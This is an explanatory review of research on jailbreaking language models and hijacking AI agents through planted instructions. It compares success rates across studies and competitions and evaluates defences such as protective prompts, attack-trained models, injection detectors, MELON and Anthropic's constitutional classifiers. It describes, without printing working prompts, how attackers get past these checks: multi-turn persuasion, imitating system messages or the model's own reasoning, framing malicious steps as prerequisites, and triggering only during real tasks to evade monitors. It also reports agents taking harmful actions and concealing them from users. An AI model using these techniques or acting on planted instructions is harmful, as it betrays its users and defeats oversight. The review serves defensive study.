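Automated attackers can now hold these conversations without human help. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver gave four reasoning models written instructions to jailbreak nine other models. Each attacker pursued 70 harmful requests with each target, over 10 turns per request, which produced 25,200 replies. The requests covered seven categories, including cybercrime, poisons and weapons. Three language models scored every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed guidance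 that a layperson could follow. The researchers also scored a sample of 100 replies themselves, and their average scores agreed closely with those of the three models.

The headline success rate of 97.14% is the share of requests (68 of 70) that drew a top-scoring reply from at least one target in conversation with at least one attacker, not the chance that a given conversation succeeds. Each request had 36 pairings of attacker and target, which gave it 360 chances to count as a success. The share of individual replies that received top scores was much lower, ranging across categories from 2.31% for drugs to 7.89% for cybercrime.

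Across all four attackers, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring reply to two of the 70 requests (2.86%), compared with 61.43% for GPT-4o and 90% for DeepSeek-V3. When the researchers put the same requests to the targets directly, no model exceeded 4.28%. This is better evidence for the effect of conversation than Cisco's comparison because the requests stayed the same, although the attackers also got up to 40 replies per request instead of one. Most of the attackers reached their highest score before the tenth turn, and longer conversations did not raise the success rate.

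The attacker's ability also made a large difference. DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring reply from at least one target for 90% of the requests, while Qwen3 235B did so for only 12.86%, partly because it often revealed its plan to the target. The researchers also tried DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering, as an attacker on a subset of the requests, and only 4 of 900 replies received the top score. They conclude that reasoning ability is essential for such attacks, but Qwen3's low rate suggests that it isn't sufficient.

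These attackers were autonomous only once a conversation had begun. The researchers had refined the instructions through extensive testing, and a brief order to jailbreak the target didn't work. But someone who obtained good instructions could reuse them without expertise. The institute's timings of human experts don't reflect this possibility.

Hagendorff and colleagues also tested ending every incoming message with a fixed reminder to refuse if the conversation had turned harmful. When DeepSeek-R1 attacked using ten of the requests, only 5 of 900 messages drew a top-scoring reply. They did not revise the attack to get around the reminder or measure whether it made the targets less helpful.

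### Average and worst-case attacks

*TeleAI-Safety*, from China Telecom's AI institute, covers more kinds of attack than the other studies. Chen and colleagues assembled 342 requests that leading models consistently refuse when asked plainly. They ran 15 attacks against nine closed models and 19 against five open models, whose weights anyone can download. The average ASR across attacks ranged from 11% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 42% (Grok-3) for closed models, and from 31% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 51% (Vicuna-7B, an older model) for open models.

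These averages understate the danger, because a real attacker would choose the attack that works best. Claude 3.5's rate was 1% against several of the attacks and 40% against the strongest. GPT-4.1's ranged from 9% to 88%. An attack that adapts over several rounds was the most successful against seven of the nine closed models, which fits the evidence that conversation helps the attacker. But Chen and colleagues developed that attack themselves and may have put more work into it than into the others.

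The choice of judge could also change these rates a great deal. When 19 automated judges scored the same Vicuna-7B answers to one of the attacks, the attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the judge. Differences of a few points between models in the benchmark are therefore weak evidence that one model is more robust than another.

### Why the rates run from under 1% to over 90%

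The experiments by Hagendorff and colleagues alone cover almost the whole range of failure rates, from 0.4% of replies with a weak attacker to 97% of requests with all pairings combined. Much of the variation in published rates comes from how capable and persistent the attacker is, and from whether researchers count replies or requests.

How often models give way also depends on the topic. Davies's figures of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content imply a 30-fold difference in effort. The institute gives two likely reasons: some developers add monitoring that covers only one category of request, and a category with few legitimate uses is easier to block without hindering ordinary users. In Cisco's multi-turn test, the success rate of attacks across all 15 models ranged from 3.7% for bomb threats to 61.3% for murder. Those extremes are a poor guide to how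 well models handle each subject in general, because they rest on only 54 and 75 attacks and Cisco chose difficult prompts for violent subjects.

Two studies may also attack different systems under the same model name. One may test the model alone, while another tests it behind classifiers that screen messages and replies. Chen and colleagues think such filters are one reason closed models did better in their benchmark. Cisco's rate for a model without a product's filters therefore can't be used to predict the cost of breaking the finished product, and FAR.AI's $14,000 can't be converted into a rate.

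Newer models are often harder to jailbreak, but greater capability doesn't reliably bring greater robustness. The UK AI Security Institute found that models' scores on a test of difficult science questions accounted for about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attacks from a public competition (R² = 0.097). The competition involved agents, so the figure may not carry over exactly to chat. But Chen and colleagues' results point the same way, with an average ASR of 28% for GPT-5 and 21% for the older o1. In Cisco's test, multi-turn attacks succeeded about twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against its two smaller versions.

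The type of attack may explain why progress looks steadier on other benchmarks. Conley and Chang cite an analysis by Ren and colleagues, who found that general capability correlates closely with resistance to static attacks but much less with resistance to adaptive ones. A developer's scores on a fixed list of attacks could therefore improve with every new model while its models get little better at resisting an attacker who adapts. The institute thinks the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer has put into them.

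### Which differences between models hold up?

Four teams tested models from the same four developers, using different requests, attackers and measures of success:

| Developer | Chen and colleagues, average ASR | Hagendorff and colleagues, requests broken | Conley and Chang, multi-turn ASR | FAR.AI, universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11% | 3% | 11–16% | None found below $14,000 |
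| OpenAI | 21–38% | 34–61% | 12–25% | None found below $14,000 |
| Google | 38% | 71% | 73% | Found at far lower cost |
| xAI | 38–42% | At most 71% | 43–88% | Found at far lower cost |

Anthropic's models had the lowest rates of the four developers in the first two studies and were level with OpenAI's best in the other two. Google's and xAI's were among the weakest each time. The pattern recurs across several generations of models and very different methods, so it is unlikely to come from one team's choice of requests or judge. The size of the gap is much less certain. Neither Hagendorff and colleagues nor Conley and Chang measured how often the same models refuse harmless requests, so some of Anthropic's advantage could come from greater caution in general. The evidence on Amazon is thinner, because only Cisco tested its models and the two halves of that test gave conflicting results.

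The evidence for a gap between open and closed models depends on what the attacker does, and the gap is modest if the attacker only sends messages. Across the 15 attacks that Chen and colleagues ran on both groups, the ASR averaged 40% for open models and 32% for closed ones. Individual open models can do well. Llama 3.1 70B was the second most resistant of the nine models Hagendorff and colleagues targeted, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Davies said open models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed systems, but according to the institute's own report, they take about as long to break as the less well-defended closed ones.

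An attacker who downloads a model's weights can alter the model directly as well as send it messages. The institute notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals, and that the attacker can switch off any separate monitoring. The developer can't fix a weakness in copies people have already downloaded. Jailbreak rates for open models therefore apply only to the version the developer released, which someone determined to misuse the model has little reason to leave unchanged.

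This limits how long safeguards on closed models can keep a dangerous capability out of reach. In late 2025 the institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in general capability. Strong safeguards can still delay misuse during that time, and the institute hopes governments and companies will use the delay to prepare.

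## Which defences hold when the attacker adapts to them?

When researchers adapt their attacks to a published defence, they nearly always break it, but the effort required ranges from a dozen tries or fewer to days of skilled work. For a company choosing a defence, that difference can matter more than whether the defence can be broken at all. The defences compared here act on the model or on its input and output text. Designers can also restrict an agent's actions, which limits the damage when an attack succeeds.

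### How the defences work

The simplest defence is to add text to the model's input. With prompt sandwiching, the software around Maria's shopping assistant repeats her request after each product page, so that her instruction is the last thing the model reads. Spotlighting puts special markers around part of the input to help the model tell trusted from untrusted text. RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, searches automatically for a phrase that makes the model refuse a collection of known attacks. Protective prompts take almost no extra computation, but they help only if the model gives the added words more weight than the attacker's.

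Developers can also train the model on known attacks, paired with the responses they want. StruQ and MetaSecAlign do this for injected instructions. Circuit Breakers, another defence against jailbreaks, targets the model's internal activations. The training pushes the activations away from their usual pattern on harmful material and keeps them as they were on harmless material. A model that begins a harmful answer should then produce nonsense. This is meant to work however the attacker words the request, because different jailbreaks for the same request have to produce similar activations.

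Developers can train a reasoning model on the text of a safety policy so that it works out whether a request falls under the policy before it answers. OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment. The reasoning gives the model a chance to identify what the user is really asking for when a harmful request is disguised. It also makes answers slower and more expensive, and an attacker can try to influence the reasoning as well as the answer.

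A classifier is a separate program that scores text and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. An input classifier checks the user's message or a web page, and an output classifier checks the model's answer, sometimes while the model is still writing it. Most published injection detectors are small language models fine-tuned on examples of attacks and harmless text. A perplexity filter blocks only text that a language model rates as very improbable, such as the gibberish that some automated attacks produce.

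Two other detectors, Data Sentinel and MELON, test how a piece of text affects a model's behaviour. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the word, Data Sentinel flags the text as an attack. MELON runs the agent a second time, with the user's request replaced by a neutral request for a summary. If the agent repeats any tool calls from the first run, those calls probably came from instructions planted in the text it read.

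### Twelve published defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues studied 12 defences: three protective prompts, three training methods, four detectors, and the two tests that rely on a secret. The reported attack success rates against most of them were near zero. The study appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and then at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

The team used four kinds of attacker, which all repeatedly propose a text, score its effect on the target and use the most promising candidates to guide the next proposal. The gradient attacker calculates which token changes would help most. The reinforcement learning attacker is a language model that gets five rounds per session to improve its text, in 32 sessions for each target, and training reinforces whatever worked. The search attacker uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite the best texts so far, with up to 800 queries to the target.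 The fourth attacker was a group of more than 500 participants in a public competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Nasr and colleagues did not run every attacker against every defence. They chose the ones they thought most likely to succeed, and the best automated attacks had these results:

| Defence | Type | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Protective prompt | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Protective prompt | 95% |
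| RPO | Protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 94% |
| Model Armor | Detector | 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Secret test | 95% |

The rates for spotlighting, sandwiching and the four detectors are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rate for MELON is for Llama 3.3 70B. In the agent tests, a rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one of up to 800 attempts succeeded. The tests used different benchmarks, following the original papers, so the table is a poor guide to which defence is best.

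The two protective prompts for agents show how misleading a static test can be. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks, the benchmark's own fixed attack succeeded against them in 0% to 28% of cases, depending on the model, while the search attack succeeded in 95% or more. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded in 28% of cases with spotlighting and 30% with no defence, so spotlighting hardly helped even against an attack that wasn't adapted to it.

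Many successful attacks presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to take before it could complete the user's request. Sandwiching can't help against these attacks, because it reinforces a request that the agent is already carrying out.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that agents with protective prompts are no more robust than agents with no defence. Their results for GPT-5 Mini partly contradict this. The search attack broke 75% of scenarios when that model had no defence, 69% with sandwiching and 47% with spotlighting. The drop to 47% is too large to be explained by the choice of 80 scenarios, but it could still be due to luck in the search, which ran once per scenario and varies a lot between runs. The team expects that an attack with a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini in most scenarios too.

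Training models on known attacks worked no better. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2%, but the search attack raised it to 96%. The reinforcement learning attacker broke StruQ in every case, often by imitating messages from the system. It also succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which is more surprising because that method was supposed to work however the attack was worded.

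Image classifiers trained against a fixed set of altered pictures also failed as soon as attackers adapted. Only training that kept searching for new attacks made them robust, and only against the kind of attack it searched for. The instruction-hierarchy training by Guo and colleagues at OpenAI included an attacker that kept searching for new attacks, which may be why it improved GPT-5-Mini's resistance to adaptive attacks.

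The detectors had a different problem, because many successful injections looked like routine office notes, such as a reminder that company policy requires an extra step. A detector that blocked all such text would also block much legitimate text. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four, cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's utility from 74% to 39%. PromptGuard left utility almost unchanged at 72%, but with it in place the search attack still succeeded in 94% of scenarios. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful as one part of a larger defence, because they stop unsophisticated attackers.

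Against MELON, the search attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and in 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. The informed attacker wrote instructions that took effect only when the agent was working on the user's real request. Against Data Sentinel, a hijacked model performed the attacker's task instead of its own with above 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence, and the hijacking text passed the secret-word check every time.

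People did better than the automated search. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because it sets the combined successes of up to several hundred participants against one run of the search, but the strongest individual also beat the search, with a 75% success rate.

The competition also ran the same task with and without each defence. For four of six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with spotlighting than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. Spotlighting probably didn't make the agents more vulnerable, since the people who attacked the two versions may have differed in skill or persistence, but the result gives no sign that it protected them. MELON reduced the success rate for most models, from 11.1% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5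 Pro with reasoning switched on. Participants still produced 69 successful attacks against MELON, though they often needed many more submissions.

None of the 12 defences relied on reasoning about policy. The competition offers some indirect evidence, because it included Gemini models with and without reasoning. In the undefended versions of the tasks, attacks succeeded more often against the reasoning model in four comparisons and less often in two. In Cisco's jailbreak conversations, by contrast, switching on reasoning halved the attack success rate for Grok 4.1 Fast. Both tests measure the effect of reasoning in general, so they don't show how much a written policy would add. The results may also differ because the two tests used different types of attack. A model that reasons longer about a suspicious request has more chance to recognise it, but if a planted instruction looks like part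 of the task, more reasoning may only help the model carry it out.

### Is it adaptation, or just more tries?

A fixed attack template got one try at each scenario, while the search attack got up to 800. Some of the gap between 1% and 95% could therefore come from the extra tries. Two other studies help separate their effect from that of adaptation.

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on agents built on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. The defences were three detectors, three protective prompts, fine-tuning on attacks, and a program that paraphrases outside text before the agent reads it. The attackers had full access to the agent and the defence, and used gradients to find a string of tokens to add to each planted instruction. With the string added, the attacks succeeded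 more than 50% of the time against every defence. Without the string or any defence, the planted instructions succeeded in 56% of cases on Vicuna and 9% on Llama.

The most useful comparison in this study is between strings optimised against an undefended agent and strings optimised against the defence:

| Defence | Agent | General string | String adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
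| Perplexity filter | Llama 3 8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama 3 8B | 8% | 54% |

The attacks in both columns use an automated search, so the increase comes mainly from aiming the search at the defence. The perplexity filter caught 65% of the general strings, which were gibberish, but only 1% of the adapted strings, which a different search method kept readable. A fine-tuned detector caught 61% of the plain instructions, but only 1% of the adapted attacks on Vicuna and 10% of those on Llama.

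Zhan and colleagues used only 100 test cases and did not test combinations of defences or measure how the defences affect legitimate tasks. Their attackers also knew far more than someone posting a product review would. The study is good evidence that a well-informed attacker who adapts to these eight defences can get past them, but it gives little idea of how often a real attacker would.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, used attackers that saw only the target's answers and a score. A language model attacked another language model in 21 scenarios, such as a reviewer who must not accept a weak paper or a coding assistant with access to a previous user's password. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could learn from earlier replies, while the defender started afresh each time. The defenders wrote their decisions in a structured form, and no real tools were involved.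 Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, for a total of 945 contests:

| Defender | ASR after one round | ASR within 15 rounds | Within 15 rounds, broader scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% | 22.2% |

The ASR was still rising at the fifteenth round, so none of these rates is an upper limit. The rates also depend on how the researchers count a leak. The main scoring counts leaks only in particular parts of the answer, while the broader scoring also counts protected text elsewhere, even in a refusal. Some of these extra cases only repeat text that the attacker had supplied. Switching between the two scorings reverses the order of Opus and GPT-5.4. The ICML 2026 abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%, for the same number of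 contests.

To test whether the attacker succeeded by adapting or just by trying repeatedly, the team reran three of the scenarios with an attacker that could not see its earlier attempts or the replies. With the same limit of 15 tries, that attacker won none of 36 contests, while the attacker with a memory won 13. The sample is small, and the true success rate without memory could be as high as about 10%. Even so, repeated tries alone can't account for most of the successes.

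Jain and colleagues also replayed the input sequences from 62 successful attacks. The sequences succeeded in 67% of trials against their original target model, but in only 12% against the other two models. This helps to explain the low attack success rates in static tests, since a new model can resist nearly all the attacks developed against other models and still have serious weaknesses of its own.

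One of the team's experiments gives some support to protective prompts. The researchers added a paragraph telling the defender to trust the main text over any later addition that contradicts it. Across six scenarios, the ASR fell from 40.7% to 25.9%, even though the attacker could adapt for up to 15 rounds. In two scenarios where the attacker falsely claimed authority, its successes fell from 23 in 90 contests to none. In the password scenario, the attacker succeeded in 18 of 45 contests both with and without the paragraph.

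This result can be reconciled with the failure of spotlighting and sandwiching. The paragraph describes almost exactly the trick that attackers used in the two scenarios where it worked best, and 15 rounds gave them little time to find another. A warning about a known trick can help, but it may also cause errors. If Maria's assistant ignored every later statement that contradicted an earlier one, it would miss a seller's honest correction to a delivery date.

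### Classifiers that took much longer to break

The strongest evidence for a defence comes from Anthropic's work on classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. For instance, it may explain school chemistry but not help anyone purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes thousands of permitted and forbidden requests and answers. The researchers add translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks, then train an input classifier and an output classifier on the results. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if that likelihood is too high.

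Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. The company estimates that they spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody managed this, although nine of the 113 reports described jailbreaks that got answers to more than six questions. Many of the best jailbreaks exploited the grading, either by asking harmless versions of the questions or by drawing out very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected terms.

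The prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then built a lighter version that refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the unprotected model and used 23.7% more compute. In automated tests, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to below 5%. But the human red teamers spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype and never tested the lighter version, so the 2025 results did not establish that one system could be both usable and hard for people to break.

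Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, filled much of that gap. They had found that attackers could disguise a harmful answer so it looked harmless to an output classifier that never saw the question. Their new "exchange classifier" reads the question and answer together. This made the system more robust but required 50% more compute, so they looked for ways to avoid running it on every conversation.

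Their final system begins with a linear probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from the activations the protected model produces anyway. In the researchers' example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe monitors every conversation and passes the most suspicious 5.5% or so to a full classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

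final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with the classifier works well because they tend to make different mistakes. Combining two ordinary classifiers helped less because they were more likely to miss the same attacks.

Anthropic's attackers tested four systems. A high-risk attack is one that answered more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

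| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

In an estimated 1,736 hours of red teaming against the final system, attackers found one high-risk attack, after 30 hours of work, and no jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions. When Anthropic ran the system silently alongside live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, it flagged one message in 2,000. Some of those messages were presumably real attempts at misuse, so the rate of wrongful refusals would be lower.

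The reduction in compute is large and well supported, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If high-risk attacks were as common against the final system as against the first, 198,000 attempts would find about 3.7 on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The test questions and the payments to attackers also changed between systems. The improvement in refusals depends on which system the final one is compared with. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but the older design refused only 0.073% in their own tests, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

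Some users may also be wrongly refused more often than the average rate suggests. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, and the later team found that probes flagged harmless scientific requests more often than classifiers did. A chemistry teacher's chance of a wrongful refusal is therefore probably well above one in 2,000.

The 2026 paper comes entirely from researchers at Anthropic, which sells the protected models. FAR.AI later failed to find a cheap universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, which gives the paper some independent support. But researchers have defeated layered filters, including earlier versions of Anthropic's own.

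These classifiers probably did better than the injection detectors partly because they had an easier task. Questions about making weapons have few legitimate uses, and a harmful answer has to contain the harmful information in some form, so the output classifier has something to detect. An injected instruction to send an email may look exactly like a legitimate one, and the resulting email may look legitimate too. The success of Anthropic's system is therefore weak evidence that a similar classifier could protect Maria's assistant from a planted instruction.

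### Is an attacker with an unlimited budget realistic?

Nasr and colleagues assume a powerful attacker. One could object that real attackers have limited money, time and skill, so a defence that fails these tests might still stop nearly all weaker attackers.

The researchers reply that they want to know whether a defence works, and that the resources needed to break it are a separate question. Encryption does rely on attacks being too demanding, but breaking it would take more computation than any existing technology can provide. They think a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours does not offer that kind of security. They accept that future work should examine how few resources an attacker would need to achieve the same results.

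In their own data, the median successful search against Gemini 2.5 Pro took 13 queries with no defence, 14 with spotlighting or sandwiching, 20 with MELON, 21 with PromptGuard, 22 with Model Armor, 30 with Protect AI and 46 with PIGuard. The objection therefore has little force against these particular results, because most successful attacks used only a small part of the 800 queries allowed. The medians leave out the scenarios that the search never broke, so they somewhat understate the protection, especially for PIGuard.

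The assumptions about access are more open to challenge. The search program that attacked the detectors received their confidence scores after each try. Someone who plants an instruction in a product review usually can't see the assistant's response, and may get only one chance before a customer reads the page. But the attacker can often rehearse by signing up for the same shopping service and testing reviews on a private account. The replay experiment by Jain and colleagues suggests that rehearsal works, since recorded attacks succeeded again on the same model in two-thirds of trials. Rehearsal would be much less useful to an attacker who doesn't know which model the assistant runs on.

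For injections, even a large percentage increase in cost may not deter anyone. If each query costs the attacker 10p, PIGuard raises the median cost of a working attack on Gemini from £1.30 to £4.60. The attacker pays this once and can then post the attack in a review that thousands of shopping assistants will read. To deter the attacker, a defence would have to raise the cost above the expected gain from all those victims, or make each attack stop working soon after its first use.

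Jailbreaks for weapons information differ because a single user needs a long series of correct answers. Sharma and colleagues model this as a multi-step process, with odds based on their most successful participant, who got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. In the simplest version, an attacker with a 60% chance of a full answer at each of ten steps has a 0.6% chance (0.6^10) of getting all ten. This calculation understates the attacker's chances because it treats the steps as independent and allows no second tries. It does explain why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks, since one of those would make every step easy.

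The provider can also see the attacker's repeated failures, and can close the account or study the attempts to improve the classifier. A defence that takes 30 hours to break therefore gives the provider 30 hours to notice the attack. Someone attacking a downloaded model or detector can practise without being noticed, so the number of tries matters much less.

An attack that gets past a classifier may also make the model worse at the task. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 using difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly in normal use, but 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under the other. An attacker without scientific training would have no easy way to tell which answers were wrong. The two jailbreaks lowered accuracy by different amounts, though, so a better one might lower it less.

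## How often are agents hijacked by instructions planted in what they read?

The two largest public competitions on attacking agents reported their results in different units, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between them. In the 2025 competition, attackers broke every model in every scenario. In the second, published in March 2026, they succeeded in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model. Gray Swan, which sells security testing for AI systems, ran both competitions.

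### Two competitions on one scale

In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), Zou, Lin and colleagues report on a four-week challenge held in March and April 2025. Participants attacked agents in simulated workplaces, and an attack succeeded if the agent broke the rules of its deployment. In one scenario, a medical assistant disclosed another patient's records. Participants could attack as the agent's user or plant text in material the agent would read. The later Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, run by Dziemian and colleagues, allowed only planted text.

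| | 2025 challenge | 2026 Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success rate per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Scenarios broken at least once, by model | 100% for every model | 35% to 100% |

The 100% from 2025 is the share of scenarios in which someone eventually found a working attack, and it was the same for each model. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.5 did best in the Arena, where attackers succeeded against it in 13 of 37 scenarios, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 failed in every scenario they faced. These results exclude four scenarios from a trial round. The success rate per attempt was almost the same in the two competitions.

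Models had probably improved more than these similar rates suggest. The Arena's success rate was no higher even though it allowed only planted text, which was clearly the more successful method in 2025. That year, planted text worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks by the user. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8% and 4.2%. Participants chose their own methods, so this is not a controlled comparison.

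The Arena also made success harder for attackers by requiring most attacks to stay hidden from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the final answer, giving an overall rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only 24% passed that check, so its overall rate of 0.5% implies a harmful action in about 2% of attempts. The higher figures are more relevant to someone who cares mainly about the harm, because Maria still loses her money if her shopping assistant sends it to a stranger and then tells her.

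Attackers also made fewer attempts in the Arena. On average, they made about 1,900 attempts on each model in each scenario in 2025, compared with about 600 in the Arena and only about 320 for Opus 4.5. Successes against each model accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the Arena, so attackers would probably have broken Opus 4.5 in more than 13 scenarios if the competition had run longer.

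The models were about a generation apart. The 2025 challenge included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, while the Arena included the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families. The competitions differed in so many other ways that we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement came from newer models.

In 2025, Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 attacks that had already worked and tested them on 19 models. A single query broke between 20% and 60% of scenarios. Most agents failed in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 queries, and for most models ten were enough. These results show what an attacker with a good collection of attacks could do. Someone starting from nothing would need many more tries.

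### How the Arena tested agents

In each of the Arena's scenarios, the organisers kept the harmful action close to the agent's legitimate task. An attack might be designed to make an agent add a backdoor (a hidden way into the software) while fixing a bug, or approve a bad change while reviewing a colleague's code. Such an attack is harder to notice than an order unrelated to the work.

Attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time on tool calls, 3.13% in computer use and 2.51% in coding. The coding scenarios used transcripts from real coding tools. In the other scenarios, a language model or a prepared script supplied many of the tool outputs. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the real transcripts looked more like the models' safety training. The low rate for coding may therefore reflect how the organisers built the scenarios, and agents in other settings might also resist more attacks if the material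 were more realistic.

The ranking of surfaces also varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 16.2% of attempts when it operated a computer and 8.9% when it called tools. Opus 4.5 also failed more often when operating a computer (1.1%) than when calling tools (0.6%), but every other model failed most often when calling tools.

Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, and its models did best. Staff from OpenAI and Meta, whose models also took part, co-wrote the paper. To guard against one source of bias, the organisers hid the models' names and listed the models in a different order for each participant. Most models faced 130 to 160 attackers, and the organisers found no clear relation between the number of attackers and the attack success rate.

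A few skilled participants still had a large influence on the results. The organisers judged each submitted attack on a single run, although the same text may work on one run and fail on the next. Most models ran with reasoning switched off. The organisers also asked developers to disable the filters that normally screen an agent's inputs and outputs, so the competition measured the models and not the products built on them. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the absolute rates as a measure of security in real use.

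### Attacks that carry over to other models

After the competition, the organisers collected 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each pairing of model and scenario, and ran them against the 13 original models and two new ones. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% against Opus 4.5. These rates are much higher than in the competition because every attack had already worked at least once.

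Whether an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it had first defeated. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. None of the attacks developed against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A year earlier, Zou and colleagues had also found that attacks on the more robust models transferred most widely.

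Jain and colleagues replayed attacks between three leading models and found that only 12% worked on a model other than the original target. That average may hide large differences between models. In the Arena, attacks originally aimed at GPT-5 and Grok 4 worked only 1% to 5% of the time against Opus 4.5, while attacks originally aimed at Opus 4.5 often worked against both. An attacker who doesn't know which model runs Maria's assistant would therefore do best to practise on the most robust model available.

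The Arena's collection of stored attacks is an easy test for a strong model. Most of the attacks were collected against less robust models, which attackers broke more often, and attacks on weak models rarely work on strong ones. The public part of the collection is an extreme case because its 95 attacks, all on Qwen3 VL, failed against every closed model in the study. A company that tested one of those models with it would expect an attack success rate close to zero.

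Some attacks worked in many scenarios with only a few words changed. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical texts that presented the whole interaction as a simulation, and together they succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Across all attempts, the most successful strategy was imitating the model's own reasoning, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge a passage's source partly by its style. But that strategy succeeded in only 4.3% of attempts, not far above the 3.2% average, so a defence against it alone would have stopped only a small part of the attacks.

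### Are more capable models harder to hijack?

Dziemian and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between the models' attack success rates and their scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be slightly harder to hijack (correlation −0.31, p = 0.3). With only 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, so the data are compatible with either a strong protective effect or a small harmful one. Either is possible because a more capable model might be better at recognising a planted instruction or better at carrying it out.

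Similarly capable models can differ in robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. In 2025 Zou and colleagues found a large difference in robustness between o3-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI models of comparable ability. Zou's and Dziemian's teams both conclude that capability alone doesn't make an agent robust, and Dziemian's team attributes more of the difference to a model's family and training than to its capability.

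Among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones were hijacked less often in the Arena, with rates of 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's later tests do not show this order.

### One developer's results, surface by surface

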